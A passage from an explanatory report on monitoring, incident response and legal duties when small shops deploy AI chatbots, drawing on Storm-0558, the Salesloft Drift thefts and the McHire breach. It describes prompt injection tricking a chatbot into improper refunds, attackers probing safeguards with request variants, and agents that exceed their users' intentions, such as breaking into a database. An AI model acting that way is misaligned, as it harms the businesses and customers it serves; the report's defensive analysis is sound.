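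Netlify did not comment. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that public apps were supposed to be accessible and that users could change the setting with one click. A year earlier, in 2025, when Lovable was being criticized, Masad had said that "we can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs". Replit's list of customer duties now includes reading the code its agent writes, especially the parts that handle logins and data. Masad was right about novice developers, and his argument also applies to Replit's customers.

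### What the shop has to decide

Only the business can decide what its chatbot may promise, which records it may read and how much it may spend, but the owner doesn't need to understand security to make those decisions. A vendor could ask a few questions during setup and have its software enforce the answers.

| Question for the owner | If the owner skips it |
|---|---|
| May the chatbot offer discounts or promise delivery dates? | It quotes the shop's published policies and offers nothing more |
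| What may it look up? | Only the orders of a customer who has logged in |
| How much may it refund per order, and per day? | Nothing; it passes refund requests to a person |
| Who approves anything above that? | The account owner, and the request waits |

The vendor could make the questions even easier to answer by using records it already has. For example, the setup page might show that the shop gave five refunds last week, the largest for $80, and suggest limits of $100 per order and $300 per day. The owner would then need only a minute to accept these limits or choose lower ones. If the owner later tried to raise the daily limit to $5,000, the page could warn that the shop might lose that much in one night if someone tricked the AI.

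Vendors have a commercial reason to resist cautious defaults. In a free trial, a chatbot that can't issue refunds on its first day looks less impressive than a competitor's chatbot that can. A short setup would reduce this disadvantage, since an owner who wants automatic refunds could turn them on within minutes.

Limits on what the chatbot may promise are the hardest of these decisions to enforce. The vendor's software can make the checkout reject any discount code the shop didn't create, but it can't reliably recognise every sentence a customer might take as an offer. The vendor can have the chatbot copy prices and delivery terms word for word from the shop's pages, which the owner has to keep correct anyway.

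## Who should monitor the system in use?

A thief who takes $90 a week will never reach the furniture shop's daily refund cap of $300, so somebody has to notice the pattern to stop the thief.

### What each party can see

No company has all the evidence of a false refund claim.

| Party | Can see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests from thousands of businesses, including the same trick in many places | Whether the table was really damaged |
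| Application vendor | Conversations, refunds and other tool use at all its shops | What arrived at the customer's door |
| Shop | Complaints, returned goods, bank statements, regular customers | Attacks on other shops |

If 2,000 shops use a vendor's finished chatbot, their requests may all reach the model provider under the vendor's account, and the provider may not know which shop a suspicious message came from.

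CoSAI asks whoever serves the model to monitor its outputs, the platform provider to give notice of incidents on its platform, and users to report anything odd. It warns that incident response stalls when nobody is clearly responsible for detection. But monitoring outputs would probably miss the $90 refund theft, because a polite message approving a refund looks harmless. The customer's five earlier claims would look more suspicious, and the vendor has a record of them.

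Even a complete record of the conversation may not explain a chatbot's mistake. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or settings. If the chatbot promised free delivery in September and the vendor changed models in October, it may be impossible to work out why the chatbot made that promise. The vendor should record these details, since the shop never sees most of them.

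Under zero data retention, the model provider finds it harder to connect one suspicious request with another. The vendor usually still has its own copy of the conversations, so it can investigate the shop's refunds. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own machine, the owner is the only person likely to read any records that exist.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the furniture shop gets busier and its chatbot handles 3,000 conversations a month. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. The table compares this shop with 10,000 similar shops.

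| Per month | One shop | 10,000 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Attacks | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| Attacks caught | 0.285 | 2,850 |
| False alarms | 30 | 300,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The shop would get about one false alarm a day and a real one every three and a half months. Checking them at two minutes each would take only an hour a month. But the owner would dismiss about 105 false alarms for every real one, and would probably stop reading them carefully long before a real one came. For half the alarms to be real, the detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% without missing any more attacks.

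A provider that watched all 10,000 shops would have the same share of false alarms. Checking the alarms by hand would take 10,000 hours a month, or more than 60 full-time employees. The provider's advantage is that it can compare flagged conversations across shops. If one gang tries the same trick at 200 shops, the detector will flag about 190 of those conversations, and software can group them into a single case. A shop monitoring alone would see only one strange conversation. The software would also group some false alarms, because many innocent customers write things like "ignore my previous message".

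The vendor can also see what the chatbot did. Suppose 50 of the shop's 3,000 conversations end in a refund. If the vendor raises an alarm only when a suspicious conversation also ends in a refund, false alarms fall from 30 a month to about 0.5. If every attack the detector catches were a successful attempt to get a refund, about 36% of the remaining alarms would be real.

The true share would probably be lower, because customers who want refunds argue more and so set off the detector more often. If they set it off three times as often, 16% of alarms would be real, still far better than 0.9%. A vendor with 2,000 such shops would then have about 3,600 alarms a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each would keep two employees busy.

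This rule would miss an attack that leaks addresses instead of taking money. To catch this, the vendor would need another rule, such as an alarm when one visitor looks up several people's orders. The vendor is still the best party to do most of the monitoring, because it can connect conversations with actions and spread the cost over many shops.

### What model providers look for now

Model providers' threat reports mostly cover people who use a model to harm others, rather than visitors who cheat a business's chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to systems for identifying dissidents. It has 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, not typical ones, so these page counts don't show how much fraud it detects.

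In each case, Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies. Its 2025 reports describe a similar response. In November, it reported that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over about ten days and notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024.

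Some of these operations are visible only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such operation from the September report. It targeted about 50 organisations, and an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

To find such patterns, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The rule now covers Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention for their own internal applications. Less capable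 Claude models keep their earlier terms, and one of these models would probably be good enough for a furniture shop's returns desk.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations the company keeps under this rule. A review usually starts when automated software flags a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can then open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

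The business may never hear about the flag. Anthropic's rules cover how long it keeps conversations and who may read them, but they don't include a commitment to alert ordinary customers when something is flagged. OpenAI promises written notice if it withdraws zero retention from a customer for particular models, which it may do to investigate a severe risk. Its staff may then read the content its software flags. If the business uses a finished chatbot from a vendor, any such notice would go to the vendor.

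Hosting services can make a change in data retention hard to miss. If a customer sets its Amazon Bedrock account to keep no data, AWS blocks requests to any model that requires retention and returns an error. This protects the customer's choice, but if a vendor switches models without checking, its chatbots could stop working.

### The log that Microsoft charged for

In 2023, the US State Department discovered a serious break-in at Microsoft only because it had paid extra for a log. A hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, was reading email that Microsoft hosted for governments and companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US government panel that included outside experts, describes what happened:

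1. The group obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. With it, the group could forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.
2. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that it also opened business and government mailboxes.
3. From May 2023, the group got into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.
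4. On 15 June, the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail. More alerts followed the next day, and it contacted Microsoft.
5. Ten days later, Microsoft realised that somebody was forging tokens with its own key.

Some of the State Department's alerts came from a rule its staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with its premium logging service. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged this time could also have been normal, but the security team investigated anyway.

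The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft for relying on a customer to detect it. But after the State Department reported the intrusion, only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

The board recommended that cloud providers supply basic audit logs by default at no extra charge. Microsoft had already begun to do so. In July 2023, it announced that customers on its standard logging plan would get the mailbox log and more than 30 other kinds of record for free. It also extended the standard storage period from 90 to 180 days.

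Charging for a record of every email that a large organisation opens is arguably reasonable, because the record takes up a lot of space and many customers never look at it. A chatbot's logs are much smaller. At 10,000 characters each, the shop's 3,000 conversations a month fill about 30 megabytes. Cloud storage costs roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so storing a year of conversations would cost the vendor less than a cent a month. Making them searchable costs more, but the vendor can build the search page once for all its customers.

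Most customers would not have caught Storm-0558 with free logs alone. The State Department also had a security centre, someone who could write the detection rule, and staff who kept investigating through a holiday weekend. The furniture shop has none of these, so the vendor has to write the rules as well as keep the logs.

Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate a breach that is discovered late. Microsoft published 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days. Microsoft also lacked the records to determine how or when the group had stolen the key. Capital One took 117 days to learn that its data had been stolen, and by then a 30-day log would no longer have covered the theft.

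### Privacy against detection

The longer a shop stores conversations, the longer a thief could steal them or an employee could misuse them. The shop's customers type in their addresses, and some may explain that they need a firmer mattress after back surgery. Conversations can also reach more people than customers expect. OpenAI may share flagged content with outside firms that help review it, though those firms keep samples only during the review. On its consumer plans, Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years and the related safety scores for up to seven. An owner who wants an AI assistant to read the week's conversations should therefore use a business account.

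Larger companies also worry about trade secrets. Many banks and law firms operate under rules about who may see certain documents, and those rules don't allow a reviewer at an AI company to see them.

But monitoring also protects the businesses being monitored. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved login details stolen from business customers, and that this kind of misuse is hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic. If a thief stole the furniture shop's API key, the shop would want someone to notice the sudden rise in use before the bill arrived.

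AI companies have been looking for ways to detect misuse without reading their customers' conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI and Anthropic in August, but by late November Anthropic had a similar system in public beta. In both systems, conversations can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and software looks for patterns across them.

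The systems differ in what happens to an alert. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more information to appeal. Anthropic's system creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, which the customer's own security team retrieves and investigates (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). Pogorelec notes that the monitoring can also catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into a database.

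These systems suit a bank. Anthropic developed its version with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the largest US banks. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for any cloud storage they use and need somebody to investigate the alerts. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Flags go unreviewed if Anthropic's staff can't look at them and the shop's owner doesn't know how to.

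The vendor could do the monitoring instead. It could keep the conversations in its own cloud storage, receive the alerts for all its shops and tell an owner only when something needs attention. Anthropic is working to support products that other companies build on Claude, though so far mainly for customers that would qualify for the system themselves.

It is less clear whether this approach can link attacks on different companies, because their conversations are stored separately. The checking software could keep a coded fingerprint of each suspicious message and compare fingerprints across customers. An exact fingerprint reveals little about the message but won't match if the attacker changes a word. A looser one could recognise similar messages but would reveal more about what people wrote.

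### What a small business needs at minimum

The furniture shop's owner can't recognise a new kind of prompt injection but can tell whether a refund makes sense. The vendor should therefore include four things in its cheapest plan:

- free logs of conversations and of everything the chatbot does;
- alerts in plain language;
- limits on spending and actions;
- a weekly selection of conversations to read.

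The vendor can keep some records longer than others. It could delete the text of ordinary conversations after 90 days and keep refund amounts, order numbers and model versions for at least 180 days, subject to any legal rules on records. This would protect most of what customers typed while leaving enough to investigate a theft discovered months later.

An alert should tell the owner what happened and how unusual it is, for example, "Your chatbot refunded 12 orders tonight. It usually refunds two." Most owners would not understand "anomalous tool invocation." The alert should also appear inside the vendor's product, where the owner can be sure it is real. After the Storm-0558 intrusion, some victims ignored Microsoft's notices because they looked like spam. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email about changing his password might be fraudulent,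 and learned only later from the FBI that someone had broken into his account.

Limits work even when nobody reads the alerts. Besides the daily refund cap, the vendor could limit how many orders one visitor can look up. If the shop pays for the model directly, it also needs a monthly spending limit in case someone steals its API key.

The weekly reading is a good way to find common mistakes but a poor way to find rare attacks. If the owner reads a random 30 of the week's roughly 700 conversations, and the chatbot misstates the delivery policy in one conversation out of 20, the owner has a 79% chance of seeing the mistake in the first week. But if an attack happens once every three or four months, the owner would come across one only about once in six years.

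The vendor can make theft easier to catch by also giving the owner every conversation that ended in a refund, about 12 a week in this example. The owner then sees every theft that went through the refund tool, next to the customer's earlier claims, and has a fair chance of recognising the $90 thief. Reading all 42 conversations each week, at a minute each, takes about three hours a month.

A shop that builds its own chatbot would have to ask its coding agent for all four protections, then check that an alert reaches the owner's phone outside business hours.

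## Who should act when something goes wrong?

An alert on the owner's phone helps only if somebody can then stop the refunds, find out what happened and tell the people affected. The table shows who can carry out each of the six stages of incident response if the furniture shop uses a finished chatbot.

| Stage | Who has the means | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Vendor; model provider, across many businesses | Pass on complaints and odd bank entries |
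| Containment | Vendor; the online-shop service, which can cut the chatbot's connection | Switch off refunds or disconnect the chatbot |
| Diagnosis | Vendor, with records from its suppliers | Say which refunds were improper |
| Repair | Vendor for the product, model provider for the model | Correct its policies and limits, replace passwords |
| Notice | Vendor knows whose data leaked | Tell its customers and the authority |
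| Compensation | Shop, then its suppliers and insurer as far as contracts oblige them | Repay customers |

The worst mismatch is at the notice stage, because the shop has to write to its customers but only the vendor can work out which ones need to be told.

A supplier can achieve the most with one decision when it makes repairs. In August 2025, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, made its AI agents ask for confirmation before standard actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* gives prompt injection as the reason. The change covered every customer's standard actions, but Salesforce could only recommend the same setting for actions that customers had built themselves.

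### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. According to CyberScoop, it could connect to 58 outside tools in 2025, including Salesforce. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held access tokens for many of these connections. An access token is a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password until someone revokes it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a thief who has a token, because the customer has already completed the login.

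An intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. In early September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder then reached Drift's cloud servers and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves searched the data they copied for passwords and keys to other systems.

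| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems |
| 8 to 18 August | Thieves use the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, and on 9 August also open a few Google email accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Both companies tell Cloudflare, a large internet services company, that it is a victim |
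| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked Drift's email tokens; Salesforce blocks Drift, then all of Salesloft's products |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its own customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's products, except Drift |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back |

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data, according to CyberScoop. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The real number of victims is probably in between, since some will not have disclosed the breach and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

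The type of connection determined who could cut off the thieves. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for Salesforce, and Google revoked those for its email service. But some customers had connected Drift to other tools with their own keys, and Salesloft told them to revoke those keys themselves in each tool. To do this, a business had to know which of its connections used keys.

Salesloft's early notices were poor. On 20 August it asked customers to disconnect Drift from Salesforce and reconnect it, and said that customers who didn't use Salesforce were unaffected. Eight days later, Google found that the intruders had also taken email tokens and advised customers to treat every Drift connection as compromised. Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, eventually dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly in August may therefore have given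 new tokens to a system that the intruders could still reach. Salesloft had reason to publish quickly, but it could have told customers to disconnect and wait before reconnecting.

Individual notices also came late or not at all. According to Cloudflare (2025), the thieves entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, and it learned of this 11 days later. It told its own customers ten days after that. The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected, but it used Drift, so it investigated and found that the thieves might have had access to one of its email accounts.

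### What a Drift customer could do alone

No customer could have prevented or discovered the break-in at Salesloft. A customer could only limit what a stolen token would open.

Customers could probably have stopped most of the thefts by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from the short list of internet addresses that Drift used. The thieves used other addresses, so this would have blocked them unless they had sent their requests through Drift's own servers. The restriction takes only a setting and a list, but the owner of a furniture shop would be unlikely to think of it. Salesloft could have given every customer the list during setup, or Salesforce could have asked for one before it accepted the connection.

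Once the theft began, the customer, Cloudflare, would have achieved little by acting fast. On 17 August, the thieves copied the text of its support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the job they had used to copy it. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from leftover logs. It also wrote tools to search the stolen text, found 104 keys to its service that its own customers had pasted into tickets, and replaced them all.

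A small business could manage a simpler version of this. Google advised searching records for words such as "password", which an office manager can do in an hour, and resetting any credentials found. It also advised reviewing Salesforce's event logs for unusual queries, which takes a specialist.

Cloudflare wrote that it was responsible for its choice of tools and that "we own the consequences". That is admirable, but Cloudflare has its own threat researchers. A twelve-person business can't check how its chatbot vendor stores tokens, so the vendor should still be responsible for them even though the business is responsible for choosing the chatbot.

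### 64 million job applications at McDonald's

Some customers can't contain an incident either. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees, the businesses that run most of its restaurants, used a recruitment site called McHire in 2025. Applicants chatted there with Olivia, a chatbot from the company Paradox.ai. On 30 June, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reported that they had been able to open any applicant's records. ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* describes how:

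1. They found a login link for Paradox.ai's staff and typed "123456" as both username and password.
2. This made them administrators of a test restaurant that Paradox.ai had set up.
3. They applied for a job there and saw that their application had a number, roughly 64,185,742.
4. They asked the system for a lower number and received another applicant's name and contact details.

The widely reported figure of 64 million seems to come from this numbering, so it probably counts applications rather than people. The researchers opened only a few records, and Paradox.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), said they had viewed five chats containing candidates' information. The company also said that no other outsider had used the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. Someone else could still have exploited the fault, because according to the researchers, anyone with an ordinary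 McHire login could have requested other people's records in the same way.

AI had little to do with it. The researchers also tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the chatbot seemed to give only preset answers.

The researchers had trouble reporting the fault. Paradox.ai published no contact for security problems and told readers on its security page that they didn't have to worry about security, so the researchers emailed people at the company more or less at random. Once they reached the right people, the response was fast. McDonald's replied within 38 minutes and asked for technical details, and the test login stopped working after an hour and 45 minutes. Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had fixed everything. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's said it had ordered Paradox.ai to act and that the problem was resolved the same day. The same-day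 claim is accurate for the login but perhaps not for the rest.

An individual restaurant could not have done any of this. Its manager saw only that restaurant's applicants, had no reason to know that the test account existed, and couldn't change how the system checked requests. The manager could have stopped using McHire, but only after learning of the problem, and doing so would not have removed the applications already stored there.

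A careful buyer would not have found a warning in Paradox.ai's security certificates either. The company announced in 2019 that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards, and its yearly tests for weaknesses later missed the old account. Two strangers noticed complaints on Reddit that the chatbot talked nonsense, and they found the account in a few hours. A vendor can make it easier for outsiders to report such problems by publishing an email address that somebody reads, which costs almost nothing.

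### Deadlines for telling people and authorities

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the furniture shop would normally be the "controller" of its customers' data, because it decides what the data is for. The vendor would be a "processor", which handles the data on the shop's behalf. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, has separate rules for serious incidents. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

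| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processor tells controller about a personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Controller tells the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR | Controller tells the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system tells the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
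| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Provider of one of the most capable models tells the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches to authorities may soon be extended from 72 hours to 96. The European Commission has proposed this and would also require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk (Arendt, *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*). Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The extra day would help a small business whose vendor answers slowly. The higher threshold would spare small firms some paperwork, but authorities would learn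 of fewer minor leaks, and many minor leaks among one vendor's customers can be the first sign of a major one.

The AI Act's reporting rule, Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the provisions that define a high-risk system and set its requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until then, the reporting duty probably doesn't apply to anyone. The furniture shop's chatbot won't be covered even after those dates, because answering questions and issuing refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Screening job applicants is on the list, so a recruitment chatbot like Olivia could be covered.

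The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it explains how providers can meet a binding duty in the Act to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code covers disasters such as deaths and stolen model files, and a run of $90 refunds is far below its threshold.

### Where a supplier may stay silent

The AI Act's incident reports go to authorities, not to customers. From December 2027, providers that correct a faulty high-risk system will also have to inform the businesses using it, but this duty won't help a shop that uses an ordinary chatbot.

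The GDPR requires the vendor to tell the shop about a leak of personal data "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in hours for this, and the message may have to pass through several companies. If a model provider took three days to tell the vendor, the vendor took three days to tell the shop, and the shop used its full 72 hours to tell the authority, the authority would hear about the leak after nine days. European regulators' guidance treats a controller (here, the shop) as aware of a leak once its processor (the vendor) has told it, so the shop would have met its deadline even though its customers would have gone nine days or more without a warning.

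Neither law requires a supplier to tell the shop about:

- a theft of money that exposes no personal data;
- a trick that worked on other shops with the same chatbot;
- a weakness that nobody is known to have used yet.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, fills part of this gap by requiring the cloud companies it covers to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents that are likely to disrupt the service. But small vendors are generally exempt, and tricking a chatbot into giving refunds doesn't disrupt the service, because the chatbot keeps working.

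The second item on the list matters most for the shop. If thieves have already robbed 200 shops, a warning is most useful to the shops they haven't reached yet. Vendors have a commercial reason to keep quiet, and publishing details too early could teach the trick to other thieves. But a vendor can warn customers without explaining the method. A message such as "Someone is tricking chatbots like yours into paying refunds. We have paused yours until tomorrow" would be enough. The law doesn't require such a message, so the contract should, with a deadline of perhaps 24 hours.

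### The first 24 hours at the furniture shop

Suppose that at 10 p.m. on a Sunday, a visitor finds a way to make the shop's chatbot pay an improper $90 refund every 15 minutes. The owner hasn't set a daily cap, and an alert reaches the owner's phone an hour later. In one version of this case, the supplier offers an off switch for refunds, an emergency contact and a template for notices, while in the other it offers none of these.

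| Time | Supplier with all three | Supplier with none |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 23:05 | Owner presses "pause refunds" after five refunds | Owner finds no such button and emails customer support |
| 23:20 | Emergency contact saves the records and blocks the visitor | Refunds continue |
| Monday 08:35 | Chatbot is answering questions as usual | Owner works out how to disconnect the whole chatbot, after 43 refunds |
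| 09:00 | Vendor reports that the visitor also saw three customers' addresses | Owner lists the refunds from the payment processor's records |
| 11:00 | Owner fills in the template and writes to the three customers | Owner doesn't know whether any data leaked |
| 16:00 | Vendor has fixed the fault; owner turns refunds back on, with a cap | Staff answer every question by hand |
| 22:00 | Loss: $450 | Loss: $3,870, and still no reply from the vendor |

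The prepared owner must report the leaked addresses to the authority by Thursday at 9 a.m., unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The template also helps with this report, because the GDPR specifies what it must contain, including the likely consequences of the breach and the measures taken.

The other owner can't report a leak without knowing about it, so three customers don't learn that a thief has their addresses and knows what they bought. That is enough information to make a convincing fake call about a delivery.

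A daily refund cap of $300 would remove most of the difference between the two shops' financial losses. The chatbot would pay three refunds at each shop on Sunday, for a loss of $270, and three more at the unprepared shop after midnight, bringing that shop's loss to $540. The cap would not help the three customers whose addresses leaked.

The owner with the unhelpful supplier could also have disconnected the chatbot on Sunday night. Online-shop services usually let a shop remove an app's access in its settings, just as Salesforce's customers could block Drift from Salesforce's side. If the shop's one-page incident plan had included directions to that setting, the loss would again have been $450. A shop can make up for a missing off switch by disconnecting the whole chatbot, but it can't replace missing records.

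An emergency contact is the most expensive of the three for the vendor. Nights and weekends total 128 hours a week. Keeping one person on duty for all of them at $40 an hour would cost about $266,000 a year, or $133 for each of 2,000 shops. A vendor with 200 shops would need $1,331 from each, more than the $1,200 the shop in the earlier example paid for its chatbot. Paying an engineer to be on call would be cheaper, but a very small vendor may not manage even that. For its customers, the off switch matters most, and it costs little to build.

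### When the off switch stops everyone

Suppliers can also cut off a product for many businesses at once. Salesforce blocked Drift at 04:09 UTC on 28 August 2025 and posted a notice half an hour later, according to Salesforce (2025). That evening it also blocked all of Salesloft's other products. These stayed disconnected for ten days, although Salesloft had found no sign of an intruder using them. Mandiant later confirmed that the intruder had only looked around in them.

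Blocking the other products was reasonable at the time, although it proved unnecessary. Salesloft had already been wrong about how far the thefts extended, nobody had yet checked whether its other products were separate from Drift, and thieves could steal all the data in an account in minutes. Salesforce used the same power again in June 2026, when it cut off an app from the company Klue to protect customers (Salesforce, 2026).

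A narrower switch makes such decisions much less disruptive. Suppose a vendor with 2,000 shops suspects on a Sunday night that a new refund trick is spreading. Each shop's chatbot handles about 100 conversations and 1.7 refunds a day.

| Switched off for one day | What it affects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chatbot | 200,000 conversations, at $5 each in lost sales or staff time | $1 million |
| Refunds only | 3,400 refunds, at five minutes of staff time each | $7,000 |

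If the trick would otherwise reach 200 shops and take $300 from each, the possible loss is $60,000. Pausing refunds is then worthwhile if the vendor thinks the suspicion has more than about a 12% chance of being correct. Switching off every chatbot would cost far more than the theft. It could still be right if the trick exposed customers' addresses, because there might be no other way to stop the exposure. Even then, the vendor should first try turning off only the order lookup.

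Businesses that are told about a shut-off can work around it, which reduces the harm. During the ten days, Salesloft published lists of what had stopped and what still worked, and explained how to import customer records from a file. According to Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025), a third company, which sells calling software, warned its users that they might see errors and offered to set up other connections. Restarting also required Salesloft's staff to help each customer reconcile records that had changed on only one side, as Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) explains.

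Drift's customers had a harder time. Salesloft told them that the chatbot would go offline "in the very near future", then gave an exact time, but couldn't say when it would return. The chatbot was gone from their websites for 11 days. A shop that relied on it for all enquiries would have needed another way for customers to get in touch, such as a separate contact form.

A Salesforce outage in May 2026 suggests how much a prepared fallback can speed up recovery. On 7 May, a fault at the company that hosts Salesforce's services disrupted several products. Salesforce moved its marketing personalisation product to working equipment, and it recovered in about seven hours. A day after the fault, Salesforce was still assessing whether it could move its marketing analytics product, and customers could only wait during the roughly 44 hours that product took to recover. The two products may have differed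 in other ways that affected their recovery times.

The furniture shop's fallback can be simple. Staff can process a dozen refunds a week by hand, and a phone number can replace the chat window for most questions. The vendor needs a more elaborate plan, because losing its model provider would interrupt service for all its customers at once. It can keep a second provider's model ready, but it has to test that model with the refund tool in advance, because a model that is easier to trick could issue fraudulent refunds.

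## What does the law require of providers and of small deployers?

If the furniture shop's chatbot wrongly promises free delivery, the customer will usually have a claim against the shop, whoever built the chatbot. The law does much less to make the vendor or the model provider prevent the mistake or pay for it. The EU's AI Act goes furthest in dividing duties along the supply chain, but its strictest rules apply to uses such as hiring and credit, not to selling furniture.

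### Who counts as a provider in the EU?

The AI Act has one set of rules for companies that make general-purpose models and another for "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a shop buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

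If the shop builds its own chatbot on an API, it becomes a provider, even if a coding agent wrote all the code. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) also treats any organisation that has developed a chatbot with its own branding as a provider. The case is less clear for a shop that buys a finished chatbot and only renames it "Sofa Sam", but the shop probably remains a deployer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a provider has to develop the system or have it developed, as well as put its name on it. Typing a name into a vendor's settings page hardly counts as development.

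The distinction already has practical effects. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A vendor can build this notice once for all its customers, while a shop with its own chatbot has to add a line above the chat window. Providers must also mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can detect it. A shop can't do this alone, and Data Protection Report expects most organisations to depend on their model providers for it.

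Deployers have to label deepfakes, which under the Act include realistic fake images of existing objects and places. A shop might therefore have to label an AI-generated picture of its best-selling sofa if the picture looks like a real photograph.

### What model providers must pass on

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Model providers may still protect their trade secrets. The amended text published by Osborne Clarke gives the right to this information to providers of AI systems, which includes chatbot vendors and shops that build their own chatbots, but not shops that buy a finished product.

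The vendor would have to test its own product even with complete documentation. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only after someone connects a model to particular tools.

A company that builds on a model can complain to the EU's AI Office if it thinks the model provider has broken the rules. The complaint has to set out the facts and the provisions concerned. It might lead the provider to improve its documentation, but it wouldn't compensate the company for any losses.

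Makers of open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless their models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, so it probably doesn't cover Amazon's Ergo.

Makers of models with systemic risk must also test their models against attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice lists four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

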